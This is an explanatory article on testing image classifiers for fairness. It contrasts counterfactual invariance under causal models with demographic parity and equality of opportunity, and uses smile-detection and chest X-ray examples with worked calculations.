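# Counterfactual invariance as a fairness test for image classifiers, compared with demographic parity and equality of opportunity

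## Image classifiers, sensitive attributes and the causal vocabulary

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on labelled pictures and then apply it to new ones. In the usual notation, X is the image, Y is the label (the class that someone recorded for the picture) and f(X) is the classifier's prediction. The sensitive attribute, A, is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not affect the prediction. A classifier passes the test of counterfactual invariance if its prediction for each picture would have stayed the same had the person's sensitive attribute been different. Two better-known tests, demographic parity and equality of opportunity, instead compare how often the classifier gives a positive answer in different groups.

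Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, use a classifier that predicts from a photograph of a face whether the person is smiling, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The task is a convenient test case because the stakes are low and anyone can check the answer by eye. But the accuracy of the label Y still depends on the people who recorded it. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, cite work by Chen and Joo that found gender bias in the annotations of face datasets, especially for facial expressions.

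In a medical version of the same set-up, X is a chest X-ray, Y records whether the patient has a finding such as pneumonia, and A is again sex, or race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly classed Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients.

### No column to delete

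Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, begins with a well-known hiring study. Faculty members assessed identical résumés for a lab manager post, some under the name John and some under the name Jennifer, and they favoured John. The experimenters could change the applicant's apparent sex by changing one word. Tabular data offer a similar convenience. COMPAS, a dataset that fairness researchers often use, stores race as a variable of its own, so an analyst can delete it or swap its value. (Deleting it seldom makes a model fair, since other columns, such as a postcode, can give race away.)

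A photograph encodes a sensitive attribute such as gender in the same pixels as everything else it shows, so the attribute can't be deleted like a column in a table. Dehdashtian and colleagues explain that blurring the face fails as a substitute because clothing and background also correlate with gender, and because many tasks need the pixels that the blur destroys, such as those showing the mouth in smile detection.

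In X-rays, a sensitive attribute may be invisible even to a human expert. Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on datasets other than the training set. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a model scores a random member of a group above a random non-member; guessing gives 0.5.) They could not identify the source of the signal. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnostic labels alone gave 0.61 at best. When they divided the image into a three-by-three grid, removing any one patch had little effect on performance, and in most cases a single patch gave almost as good a result as the whole image.

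How accurately a classifier can predict a sensitive attribute from an image depends on the attribute and the kind of image. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, trained classifiers to predict sex and got AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99 on two chest X-ray datasets, but only 0.64 on photographs of the retina.

A disease classifier may not use a patient's sex even if a network can predict it from an X-ray. Jones and Glocker also have evidence on this. They relabelled a random 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative, trained disease classifiers on the corrupted labels and tested them on clean ones. When the AUC for predicting group membership was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. When it was higher, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group, with larger drops the easier the group was to identify, and was mostly unaffected for the other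 group. We would expect this if the classifier had learned a separate rule for each group, which it could do only by detecting the attribute in the image.

### Three questions about one classifier

"Does sex affect the prediction?" can mean at least three things.

Fairness can be a question about association, meaning how predictions for existing photographs of women differ from those for existing photographs of men. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, trained a smiling classifier on the celebrity-face dataset CelebA and reported its errors separately for different groups. The classifier missed 11.2% of the smiles on faces annotated as male and 5.0% on the rest. This difference may not be an effect of sex, because sex and makeup are correlated in CelebA, and the classifier also missed 9.8% of the smiles on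 faces without heavy makeup and 4.1% on faces with it. The classifier could be responding to makeup and ignoring jawlines, or responding to jawlines and ignoring makeup, or the annotators could have applied different standards to men and women.

A question about intervention concerns how the predictions would differ if someone set each person's sex at random, regardless of what normally determines it. The intervention is written do(A=a). Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between observing and intervening with an espresso machine. The barometer reading is a good indicator of the boiler pressure, but breaking the barometer so that it reads zero doesn't change the pressure. Similarly, an image generator that imitates do(A=a) must separate the attribute from the features that usually accompany it. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020),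 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, mention one such generator that produced women with moustaches, a combination absent from the training photographs.

The counterfactual question is how the prediction for a single existing photograph would change if the person's sex had been different. Answering it requires a second image, X(a), which would have arisen for the same case had A been a. Everything that A does not cause stays the same in X(a), such as the smile, lighting and tilt of the head.

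Kaddour and colleagues illustrate the difference between interventions and counterfactuals with a picture of an object against a background. Images sampled after an intervention on the background may vary a great deal, since they share only the kind of object and the new background. Counterfactual samples should look identical to the original image except for the background. The distinction matters for fairness because an intervention yields an average over a population, in which individual changes can cancel out. If switching everyone's sex turned a thousand predictions from "smiling" to "not smiling" and another thousand the other way, the overall rate would stay the same, though two thousand people would have received a different prediction.

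Judea Pearl, who developed much of this framework, arranges the three kinds of question as a ladder, with association at the bottom and counterfactuals at the top. A model that is sufficient to answer counterfactual questions is also sufficient to answer the other two kinds, but the reverse is generally not true, however much data one collects.

### Structural causal models and the three steps

Counterfactual questions, at the top of the ladder, require a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise terms represent every influence the model leaves out, and they are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives a graph, which must contain no loops. In an example from Dash and colleagues, youth affects grey hair, and grey hair affects the image. One equation gives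 grey hair as a function of youth and noise, since some people go grey early, and another gives the image as a function of hair and a separate noise term. For chest X-rays, Jones and Glocker split the image into features caused by the disease and features caused by the sensitive attribute, with an arrow from each cause to its features.

An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others alone. A counterfactual requires one thing more, which is to hold on to the noise of the observed case. The computation has three steps, which the literature calls abduction, action and prediction:

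1. Infer the noise from what was observed.
2. Change the attribute to the value of interest.
3. Recompute everything downstream, using the inferred noise.

A one-pixel image can illustrate abduction, action and prediction. Suppose its pixel value is X = 2A + U, where A is 0 or 1 and U is noise, and the classifier outputs "yes" when X is above 4. If an image has A = 1 and X = 5, the output is "yes". Abduction gives U = 5 − 2 = 3, action sets A to 0, and prediction gives X(0) = 0 + 3 = 3. This is below the threshold, so the output changes to "no" and the classifier is not invariant for this image. An image with A = 1 and X = 4 has U = 2 and X(0) = 2, so the output is "no" before and after the change to A.

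The arithmetic is simple because the equation is known, but a different equation can give a different answer from the same data. Suppose U takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often in both groups, and compare the equation above with a rival in which X = U when A = 0 and X = 7 − U when A = 1. Under either equation, X is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 when A = 0, and 3, 4, 5 or 6 when A = 1, so no survey or randomised experiment could distinguish the two. For a picture with A = 0 and X = 3, both equations give U = 3. The original equation then gives X(1) = 5, which changes the output to "yes", while the rival gives X(1) = 4, which leaves it at "no".

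Dash and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual needs the true graph and the true equations, and that in most applications nobody knows the equations. They take the graph as known and assume that the equations belong to a family narrow enough that the data can determine which ones are correct. Any counterfactual test of an image classifier rests on some assumption of this kind, stated or not.

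With real images, nobody can solve for the noise by subtraction, so a neural network estimates it. In the method of Dash and colleagues, an encoder turns the photograph into a list of numbers that serves as U, the causal model updates the attributes, and a generator produces the new image from U and the updated attributes. *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) had set out the same three steps for deep networks. Diffusion models can now generate the image, but *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) still describes abduction, action and prediction as the way to answer a query about a particular case.

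### Confounding, selection and descendants

Three more terms explain why two variables can go together in a dataset, and which features of an image should change along with A.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives the example of sunlight, which damages skin cells and also raises vitamin D. Vitamin D levels therefore predict skin damage, although taking vitamin D supplements would not affect the skin.

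A confounder can also hide an effect. In the one-pixel example, the pictures might come from two archives of equal size. The first contains only pictures with A = 1 and dim lighting (U is 1 or 2), and the second only pictures with A = 0 and bright lighting (U is 3 or 4). The archive is then a common cause of A and U, so U is no longer independent noise, but the equation for X still holds.

| Archive | A | U | X | Output | X with A switched | Output with A switched |
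|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 3 | no | 1 | no |
| First | 1 | 2 | 4 | no | 2 | no |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 3 | no | 5 | yes |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 4 | no | 6 | yes |

Judged by association alone, the classifier appears fair, since it outputs "no" for every picture in both groups. Setting A to 1 for everyone would give "yes" for half the pictures, and setting it to 0 would give "yes" for none. The counterfactual answers differ from row to row. Two pictures with the same pixel value, 3, give different results when A changes, because their brightness came about differently.

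Selection means that cases enter a dataset for reasons connected with the variables under study. In one of Castro and colleagues' examples, doctors send patients for a biopsy only if a skin lesion looks suspicious, so images with biopsy labels do not represent skin lesions in general. Selection can also create a correlation between variables that are otherwise unrelated, such as smiling and wearing makeup. If a picture editor keeps a photograph only when the subject is doing at least one of the two, every face without makeup in the collection is smiling.

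The descendants of a variable are everything it causes, directly or through other variables, and they have to change when it does. If the model says that age turns hair grey, a counterfactual that makes a young face old but leaves the hair unchanged is missing part of the third step. Features that only correlate with the attribute stay the same. Jung and colleagues treat beard and jawline as part of what sex means in a photograph, and hair length as correlated with sex but not caused by it, so their counterfactual version of a long-haired woman is a long-haired man.

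The same correlation can call for different treatment depending on its cause. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) considers a chest X-ray dataset in which more men than women have the disease. The gap could come from physiology, demographic differences or past inequalities in health care. If male physiology raises the risk, the disease is a descendant of sex, and changing the patient's sex may change the lungs in the picture. If the hospital happened to scan men at a later stage of illness, the gap comes from selection, and the lungs should stay the same. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how the hospital came by its patients, which can't be determined from the images and labels alone.

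## The definition of counterfactual invariance and why it is causal

The term counterfactual invariance comes from research on text. Developers often test a sentiment classifier by changing a detail that should not matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and seeing whether the prediction moves. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this habit into a definition, which also works for pictures. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to A if

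f(X(a)) = f(X(a')) almost everywhere, for all values a and a' of A.

When the attribute A (Z in Veitch and colleagues' notation) has two values, X(a) and X(a') are the existing picture and its counterfactual. If A has more than two values, the prediction must be the same for all of them. "Almost everywhere" allows exceptions only among cases that together have probability zero, so a classifier that changes its answer for one photograph in ten thousand is not invariant, though it comes close.

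Four years earlier, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, had stated a similar requirement in terms of probabilities. They had decisions such as loans and insurance prices in mind, and they called the property counterfactual fairness. With f(X) for the prediction, their condition is

P( f(X(a)) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( f(X(a')) = y | X = x, A = a )

for every possible prediction y and every value a' that A can take. The bar stands for "given that". After it comes the evidence about one case, the picture x and the person's actual attribute a, and this evidence is the same on both sides. It feeds the abduction step. Replacing a with a' in front of the bar is the action step, and the prediction step then yields the probability of each answer y.

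The definition uses probabilities because the evidence may not determine all of the noise. We can't tell from a photograph of a woman how thick her beard would have been if she had been a man. X(a') is then a range of possible pictures, and the right-hand side is the probability that the classifier outputs y on a picture from that range.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that the two definitions are equivalent for any classifier whose output is a function of the image. On the left-hand side, A keeps its actual value, so X(a) is the picture x, and f(x) is a single answer, say "smiling". The left-hand side is therefore 1 for "smiling" and 0 for "not smiling". For the equation to hold, the right-hand side must have the same values, so the classifier must output "smiling" for every version of X(a') that has any chance of being the right one, which is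 Veitch and colleagues' condition.

The equivalence fails if a system adds random noise to its answers and draws the noise separately in the actual and counterfactual cases, because the probabilities can then match while the answers differ. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter definition that would rule this out, but they preferred the original, partly because they doubted that such randomness is unfair. Silva, one of those colleagues, later called changing the definition for such cases "an exercise in futility" in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). A trained image classifier normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same pixels, so either definition can be used.

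### Versions that ask for less

Some papers use the same name for a weaker property, such as the one Fawkes and Evans call distributional invariance. It has the form of Kusner and colleagues' equation but can condition on any set of variables, such as the patient's age and the hospital, which need not include the image. If these variables don't determine the prediction, the two sides of the equation can be equal even when individual predictions change.

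Fawkes and Evans give an extreme example of this. Let A and U be independent variables, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the output be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| U | Output if A = 0 | Output if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | yes |
| 1 | yes | no |

Each column contains one "yes" and one "no", so the chance of "yes" is one half whatever the value of A. Adding the hospital to the evidence doesn't change this if the hospital is unrelated to U. The distributions therefore match, even though changing A flips the output in every row. They no longer match when the image is added to the evidence. If the actual case has A = 0 and the output is "yes", then U must be 1, and with A = 1 the output would have been "no". The probability of "yes" is then 1 on one side of the equation and 0 on the other.

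The same thing can happen with a continuous risk score. In an example from *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a random variable U is uniform between 0 and 1. In one world the outcome is U under both actions, and in another it is U under one action and 1 − U under the other. In both worlds, the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1 under either action. If the outcome were a patient's risk score and the two actions were two values of A, changing A would leave a score of 0.9 unchanged in the first world and lower it to 0.1 in the second.

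Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, ask only for equal averages. They study whether chest X-ray classifiers depend on race, and their condition is

E[ f(X) | do(A=a), Z = z ] = E[ f(X) | do(A=a'), Z = z ]

where E is the expected value and Z stands for all the features of the image other than the sensitive attribute. They chose this version because, under further assumptions, a statistical test on samples can check it. They acknowledge that it is weaker than the others, since two distributions can have the same average and differ in everything else. A risk score that is always 0.5 has the same average as one that is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

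For a classifier that outputs only "yes" or "no", coded as 1 and 0, the average is the probability of "yes", so equal averages and equal distributions are equivalent. How much Z contains matters more. If A does not affect Z, and Z and A together completely determine the image, there is nothing left to average over and the condition becomes f(X(a)) = f(X(a')). If Z omits a variable like U in the exclusive-or example, a classifier can meet the condition even though every output flips when A changes. Ma and colleagues obtain Z from a neural network, and they say they have not adequately proved that it captures all the relevant factors.

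The definitions also differ in which features they hold constant. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the protected attribute A does not cause, while Shukla, restating their definition for computer vision, holds constant "all other non-protected attributes". If A is age, a classifier that responds to grey hair fails under the original definition but passes under Shukla's, which keeps hair colour fixed. Kusner and colleagues do allow an analyst to hold some effects of A fixed, but only after judging those effects acceptable.

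A claim about one person, such as "this patient would have had the same result had she been White", requires equal outcomes. Veitch and colleagues' definition supports such a claim, and so does Kusner and colleagues' if the evidence includes the image. Equal distributions or averages support only a claim about the group of patients who share the same evidence, because individual changes can cancel out within that group. Kusner and colleagues point out that ruling out cancellation, however unlikely it seems, is itself a counterfactual claim. The weaker versions are more useful for showing that a classifier fails, because if A does not affect the features held fixed and the averages still differ, some individual predictions must have changed.

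### What the attribute changes and what goes along with it

All these versions are causal because they refer to pictures that nobody has taken. Veitch and colleagues say that this makes it impossible to check their definition directly. But the definition can distinguish two kinds of classifier that look alike in ordinary data.

Suppose one smile classifier is influenced by jawlines and another by hair length. Both may output "smiling" more often for women than for men. If sex affects the jawline but not hair length, as in the causal model of Jung and colleagues, the first classifier may change its output for the counterfactual image and fail the test, while the second keeps its output and passes. Counterfactual invariance concerns only the effect of sex itself, so some readers will find it too lenient on the second classifier, which may well fare badly in a comparison of group rates.

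Classifiers learn to rely on the effects of an attribute when the attribute helps predict the label in the training data, whatever the reason for the connection. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a film review's star rating from its text, with genre as the attribute. If fans of romantic comedies rate all films generously, the name of a romantic lead predicts a good rating, although it has no bearing on what the reviewer thought. Changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" in a review then changes the model's prediction. Similarly, a classifier that detects smiles could learn to rely on beards if bearded men happened to smile less in the training photographs.

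The definition also works without a column for the attribute. Veitch and colleagues' condition changes A in the process that produced the image, so the classifier itself never has to receive A. (Somebody evaluating it does need to know or infer the attribute of the person in the picture.)

The test should not hold the picture fixed and vary only the attribute, because every image classifier gives the same answer to the same pixels and would therefore pass. For models that do receive the attribute A as an input, Silva objects that this test compares different people. If X = A + U, holding X at 5 while changing A from 0 to 1 compares someone with U = 5 to someone with U = 4.

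### Withholding the attribute

The simplest fairness rule, which Kusner and colleagues call fairness through unawareness, is that the model must not explicitly use the sensitive attribute A in its decisions. Any classifier that receives only an image meets this rule, no matter how it uses the image.

They use a car insurance example to show why the rule fails. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. Let A be race and U aggressiveness, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let a driver's preference for red cars be X = A + U, and let the number of accidents be U. An insurer that fits a straight line to X alone will predict X/2 accidents, while one that fits to both X and A will predict X − A.

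| A | U (accidents) | X | Prediction from X alone | Prediction from X and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For a calm driver (U = 0), changing A from 0 to 1 raises the first insurer's prediction from 0 to 0.5, even though that insurer ignores race. The second insurer's prediction stays at 0 because that insurer uses race to subtract the effect of race on the taste for red cars.

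However, giving the model the attribute does not always solve the problem. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a city predicts arrests from a resident's neighbourhood. Segregated housing ties neighbourhood to race, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods produces more arrests there. A regression on both neighbourhood and race still gives predictions that depend on race.

Kusner and colleagues also tested unawareness on survey data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam, without using race or sex. They fitted a causal model to the data and changed students' race in it. The predictions shifted, though less than those of a predictor that used race and sex. Changing sex had little effect because sex hardly influenced the earlier grades and exam scores in the causal model. They assumed that this causal model was true,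 so the experiment illustrates how unawareness fails but doesn't measure how badly it fails among real students.

Withholding a protected attribute is even harder with images. Gichoya and colleagues degraded chest X-rays to see what would remove the signal for race. Networks still predicted race better than chance from images of only 4 × 4 pixels. They also kept much of their accuracy when a filter had removed the broad shapes, leaving no anatomy that a person could make out. Like blurring faces, blurring X-rays therefore doesn't solve the problem.

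In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) use "invariance" to mean that a network's internal representation has the same distribution in every group. This is a condition on statistical association, unlike Veitch and colleagues' invariance, which is causal. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues point out that a network may encode only signs of disease and still reveal group membership, because the disease is more common in one group.

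Neither kind of invariance guarantees the other. In the exclusive-or example, the output reveals nothing about A, yet changing A flips it for everyone. The output of a classifier that responds only to hair length is strong evidence of a person's sex, yet the classifier is counterfactually invariant under Jung and colleagues' causal model. Removing the attribute from a network's representation is therefore no substitute for checking what happens when the attribute changes. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) likewise notes, citing earlier research on chest X-rays, that removing demographic information does not guarantee fair behaviour.

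### The part of the image that A does not affect

An invariant classifier can use only the part of the image that A does not affect. Veitch and colleagues prove that when A takes discrete values, this part is well defined and a classifier is invariant exactly when its output is a function of it.

"Part" here means information, which need not occupy a region of the picture. In the one-pixel image X = 2A + U, for example, U runs from 1 to 4, and switching A changes the pixel value by 2. An invariant classifier must therefore give the same output for 1, 3 and 5, and the same output for 2, 4 and 6, so it can use only whether the value is odd or even. In a face, sex may alter the fullness of the lips without altering whether the corners of the mouth turn up. A smile classifier could then use the curve of the mouth even though every pixel around it has changed.

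The odd-or-even solution is fragile. If switching A moved the value from 1 to 2 in even a small share of cases, the classifier would have to treat odd and even values alike, and only a constant answer would be invariant. Fawkes and Evans prove a general result of this kind for models with discrete variables. In all but a vanishingly small share of such models, an invariant function can use only variables that are not descendants of A, so if every available variable is a descendant of A, the function must be constant. The exceptions require effects that cancel exactly.

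This is a serious problem for images, because a whole photograph is a descendant of sex as soon as sex changes any part of it. A classifier can use a photograph only if we assume that the image contains components that A does not affect. Jung and colleagues make this assumption when they split the image into components that come from the sensitive attribute, the label, and other attributes such as hair length. The assumption is plausible for smiles but harder to defend for race in chest X-rays, where Gichoya and colleagues found signs of race almost everywhere they looked and could not identify what produced them.

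Whether switching A affects a classifier's output depends on the equations as well as the data. Under the rival equation for the one-pixel image, X = U when A = 0 and X = 7 − U when A = 1. Switching A then swaps 1 with 6, 2 with 5 and 3 with 4, so odd values become even and even values become odd. If a classifier outputs "yes" for odd values, switching A changes its output for every picture under this equation but for none under the first. Yet both equations predict the same data, and under both the classifier outputs "yes" for half of each group.

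Silva argues more generally that, given a predictor that satisfies demographic parity, an adversary can choose a causal model that fits all the data but under which the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues had already conceded that one should treat structural equations as provisional conjectures. The statistician Philip Dawid, whose criticism Silva discusses with some sympathy, calls such assumptions metaphysical.

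The objection is sound, so an auditor can claim only that a classifier is counterfactually invariant under a particular causal model. But to apply the definition, the auditor must state that model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that one must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider, and on what basis they count as close to the actual one. Once the auditor has stated these choices, a radiologist can object that sex does change a feature the auditor held fixed. Comparing group rates avoids these choices, but it also gives the radiologist no causal assumptions to correct.

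### Invariance without accuracy

A classifier that outputs "not smiling" for every photograph is counterfactually invariant, because its answer never changes. Silva notes that flipping a coin would also satisfy counterfactual fairness. The criterion restricts which information a predictor may use but does not measure how well the predictor uses it. Developers therefore have to add a separate aim, such as finding the most accurate invariant classifier.

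The restriction usually makes predictions somewhat less accurate. In the law school experiment, the typical prediction error (the root-mean-square error) was 0.873 for the model that used everything and 0.894 for the model that left out race and sex. It was 0.918 and 0.929 for the two models that Kusner and colleagues built to be counterfactually fair.

Requiring counterfactual invariance can reduce accuracy much more if A affects the label itself. Jung and colleagues assume that it does not, since otherwise a counterfactually fair classifier could not use the features that show the label. Kusner and colleagues consider a world in which prejudice makes some borrowers more likely to default on a loan. Even a perfect forecast of defaults would then be counterfactually unfair, and they welcome this result because it stops the lender from passing the prejudice on. But if male physiology makes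 a disease more likely, a classifier that diagnosed every patient correctly would also be counterfactually unfair.

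## Demographic parity and equality of opportunity: what they compute and what they cannot see

To measure demographic parity and equality of opportunity, an auditor runs the classifier on existing test images and counts how often it gives each answer in each group. Neither measure requires a causal model, which a test of counterfactual invariance needs, or a second version of every picture, which that test usually needs.

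### Three formulas and one table

Let the classifier output 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions:

P( f(X) = 1 | A = 0 ) = P( f(X) = 1 | A = 1 )

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that also use the label Y. Equality of opportunity compares only the cases with a positive label and requires equal true positive rates (medical papers often call this rate recall or sensitivity):

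P( f(X) = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0 ) = P( f(X) = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1 )

Equalized odds is stricter. It requires the same equation to hold for Y = 0 as well, so the false positive rates must also match:

P( f(X) = 1 | Y = y, A = 0 ) = P( f(X) = 1 | Y = y, A = 1 ), for y = 0 and y = 1

The auditor estimates each of these probabilities by the corresponding proportion of the test images. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled chest X-rays, 500 from each group, and the disease is twice as common in group 0.

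| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 500 | 500 |
| Label positive | 200 | 100 |
| True positives | 160 | 80 |
| False negatives | 40 | 20 |
| False positives | 30 | 40 |
| True negatives | 270 | 360 |
| True positive rate | 160/200 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 30/300 = 10% | 40/400 = 10% |
| Positive predictions | 190/500 = 38% | 120/500 = 24% |

Equality of opportunity and equalized odds both hold exactly, while demographic parity fails by 14 percentage points. The classifier is equally good at recognising the disease in both groups, and it gives more positive answers in group 0 because more people there are ill. (The counts don't reveal whether any patient's result would change if the patient's group did.)

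Real rates almost never match exactly, so researchers report the size of the gap. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) uses the absolute difference in true positive rates for equality of opportunity, and adds the difference in false positive rates for equalized odds. Denton and colleagues' smile classifier missed more smiles on male faces than on the others, and the gap in true positive rates was 6.2 points.

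A gap in true positive rates is harder to estimate than a gap in positive predictions, because it is calculated from only the positive cases. In the table, the true positive rate for group 1 is based on 100 images. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 10 points in true positive rates, compared with about 6 points in positive predictions. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) uses medical datasets where a group may have fewer than 100 positive cases, and gives a formula for the safety margin a developer needs. To be 95% confident that recall will be at least 50% on a test set with 25 positive cases, the developer needs a recall of about 73% on a validation set that also has 25. With 100 positive cases in each set, 62% is enough.

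The images must also be ones the classifier was not trained on. A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, and a classifier with no errors has equal error rates in every group. *OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even with tabular data. A decision tree trained for equality of opportunity with a popular fairness toolkit had a gap of 0% on the training data but 8.8% on the test data.

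### Equal rates of positive predictions

Demographic parity does not use Y, so an auditor can check it when labels are missing or suspect. It also applies regardless of how the classifier detects the attribute, which is helpful with X-rays, where nobody knows what reveals a patient's race. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues point out in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) that under parity, a person's outcome gives no information about their group.

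They also describe what a hostile company can do when nothing enforces parity. Suppose a lender shows one advertisement to people with high credit scores and a second, with worse terms, to everyone else. If nearly all members of a minority have low scores, the lender can replace the second advertisement with an insulting one and drive away most of its minority customers while keeping most of its other customers. It can do this without treating two people with similar scores differently.

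Dwork and colleagues reject demographic parity as a sufficient definition of fairness because it constrains what share of each group receives an outcome, but not which people receive it. An employer who wanted to discriminate could satisfy parity by inviting unqualified minority candidates to interviews, then cite their failure as a reason to stop inviting minority candidates. An employer can also select the wrong people through ignorance. If the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and the most talented in another go into finance, an employer who recruits finance students from both at equal rates gets weaker students from the first. Parity between whole groups also doesn't guarantee parity between their subsets. Men and women can have equal selection rates overall while older men and older women have very different ones.

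Hardt and colleagues add that a developer may select well in one group and badly in another simply for lack of training data. The hospital in the table could achieve parity by changing 70 of group 1's negative predictions to positive, giving the group 190 positive predictions. If it chose the 70 at random from the 380 negative predictions, of which only 20 are wrong, group 1 would get about 66 more false alarms and four more correct diagnoses. *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey of fairness metrics, describes this problem as laziness.

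Their other objection is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. In this example, a perfect classifier would give positive predictions to 40% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, so the hospital could equalize the two rates only by misdiagnosing some patients. Correcting every error in the table would widen the gap from 14 percentage points to 20.

Hardt and colleagues estimated what each criterion would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 with race as the sensitive attribute. They assumed that a loan is profitable if the chance of repayment is above 82%. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equality of opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. These percentages don't carry over to images, because they depend on the lender's costs and on how scores and defaults differed between groups. But the objection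 they illustrate applies wherever the true rates differ between groups.

The seriousness of the objection depends on why the rates differ. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* notes that a physiological difference may be legitimate. But if group 1 had fewer recorded cases because hospitals had refused to test its members, a classifier that reproduced the difference would be much harder to defend.

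### Equal true positive rates and the labels behind them

Equality of opportunity avoids the conflict with accuracy because a perfect classifier always satisfies it. Some imperfect classifiers, like the one in the table, also satisfy it. It applies to the people with the most to lose from a false negative, such as patients who have the disease or borrowers who would have repaid. Equalized odds also protects people with negative labels, but it reduces accuracy more.

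Both criteria treat the label as the truth. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement of Y may be unreliable or biased. *The Fairness Field Guide* cites a tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted health-care costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so they cost less when equally ill. They made up 17.7% of those chosen, and correcting the bias would have raised their share to 46.5%. Because the fault lay in the label, an audit that also used cost as the label could have missed the problem.

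For image datasets, *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* calls the corresponding problem an annotation disparity, in which annotators label different groups by different standards. Suppose radiologists missed the disease in 50 of the 400 group 1 images they labelled negative, and the classifier, trained on similar labels, flags only 10 of those 50. Every count in the table would stay the same, since those 10 are already among the 40 counted as false positives. But group 1 would actually have 150 patients with the disease, of whom the classifier finds 90. Its real true positive rate would be 60%, against 80% in group 0, and the audit would still show no gap. Relabelling some of the images could reveal the error, but further analysis of the existing counts could not.

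### Separate thresholds for each group

Most classifiers compute a score and output "yes" if it exceeds a threshold. Hardt and colleagues' repair leaves the trained model unchanged but gives each group its own threshold, so an example from group A gets a "yes" when its score exceeds t_A.

Suppose that with a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, a classifier finds 80% of the ill patients in group 0 and 60% in group 1. The hospital can lower the threshold for group 1, perhaps to 0.4, until the classifier finds 80% there too, though this will also cause more false alarms. If the scores vary continuously, one fixed threshold per group is enough to achieve equality of opportunity.

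Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because each threshold determines both a true positive rate and a false positive rate. Suppose the false positive rate is 10% in both groups, but the classifier finds 90% of the ill patients in group 0 and at best 80% in group 1. The hospital can equalize the rates by randomly replacing some of the classifier's outputs in group 0. If it keeps the output for 87.5% of the images and assigns "no" to 11.25% and "yes" to 1.25%, the false positive rate stays at 10% and the true positive rate drops to 80%. The group that is hardest to classify therefore limits the performance of an equalized-odds classifier.

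Group-specific thresholds make the decision depend explicitly on the sensitive attribute. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.4, two X-rays that both score 0.45 get different answers because the patients belong to different groups. If patients with equal scores count as similar, this conflicts with the rule that Dwork and colleagues proposed in place of parity, that similar people should be treated similarly. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that the predictor that achieves demographic parity with the smallest squared error cannot also obey a rule of this kind, under certain assumptions, including that the original predictor violates parity.

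Using a different threshold for each group is also difficult in practice because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, a system that receives only an image has no group label to choose the threshold with. Delaney and colleagues solve this by training a second classifier to infer the group, then merging the two classifiers into a single network that takes an image as input and appears not to use the group attribute.

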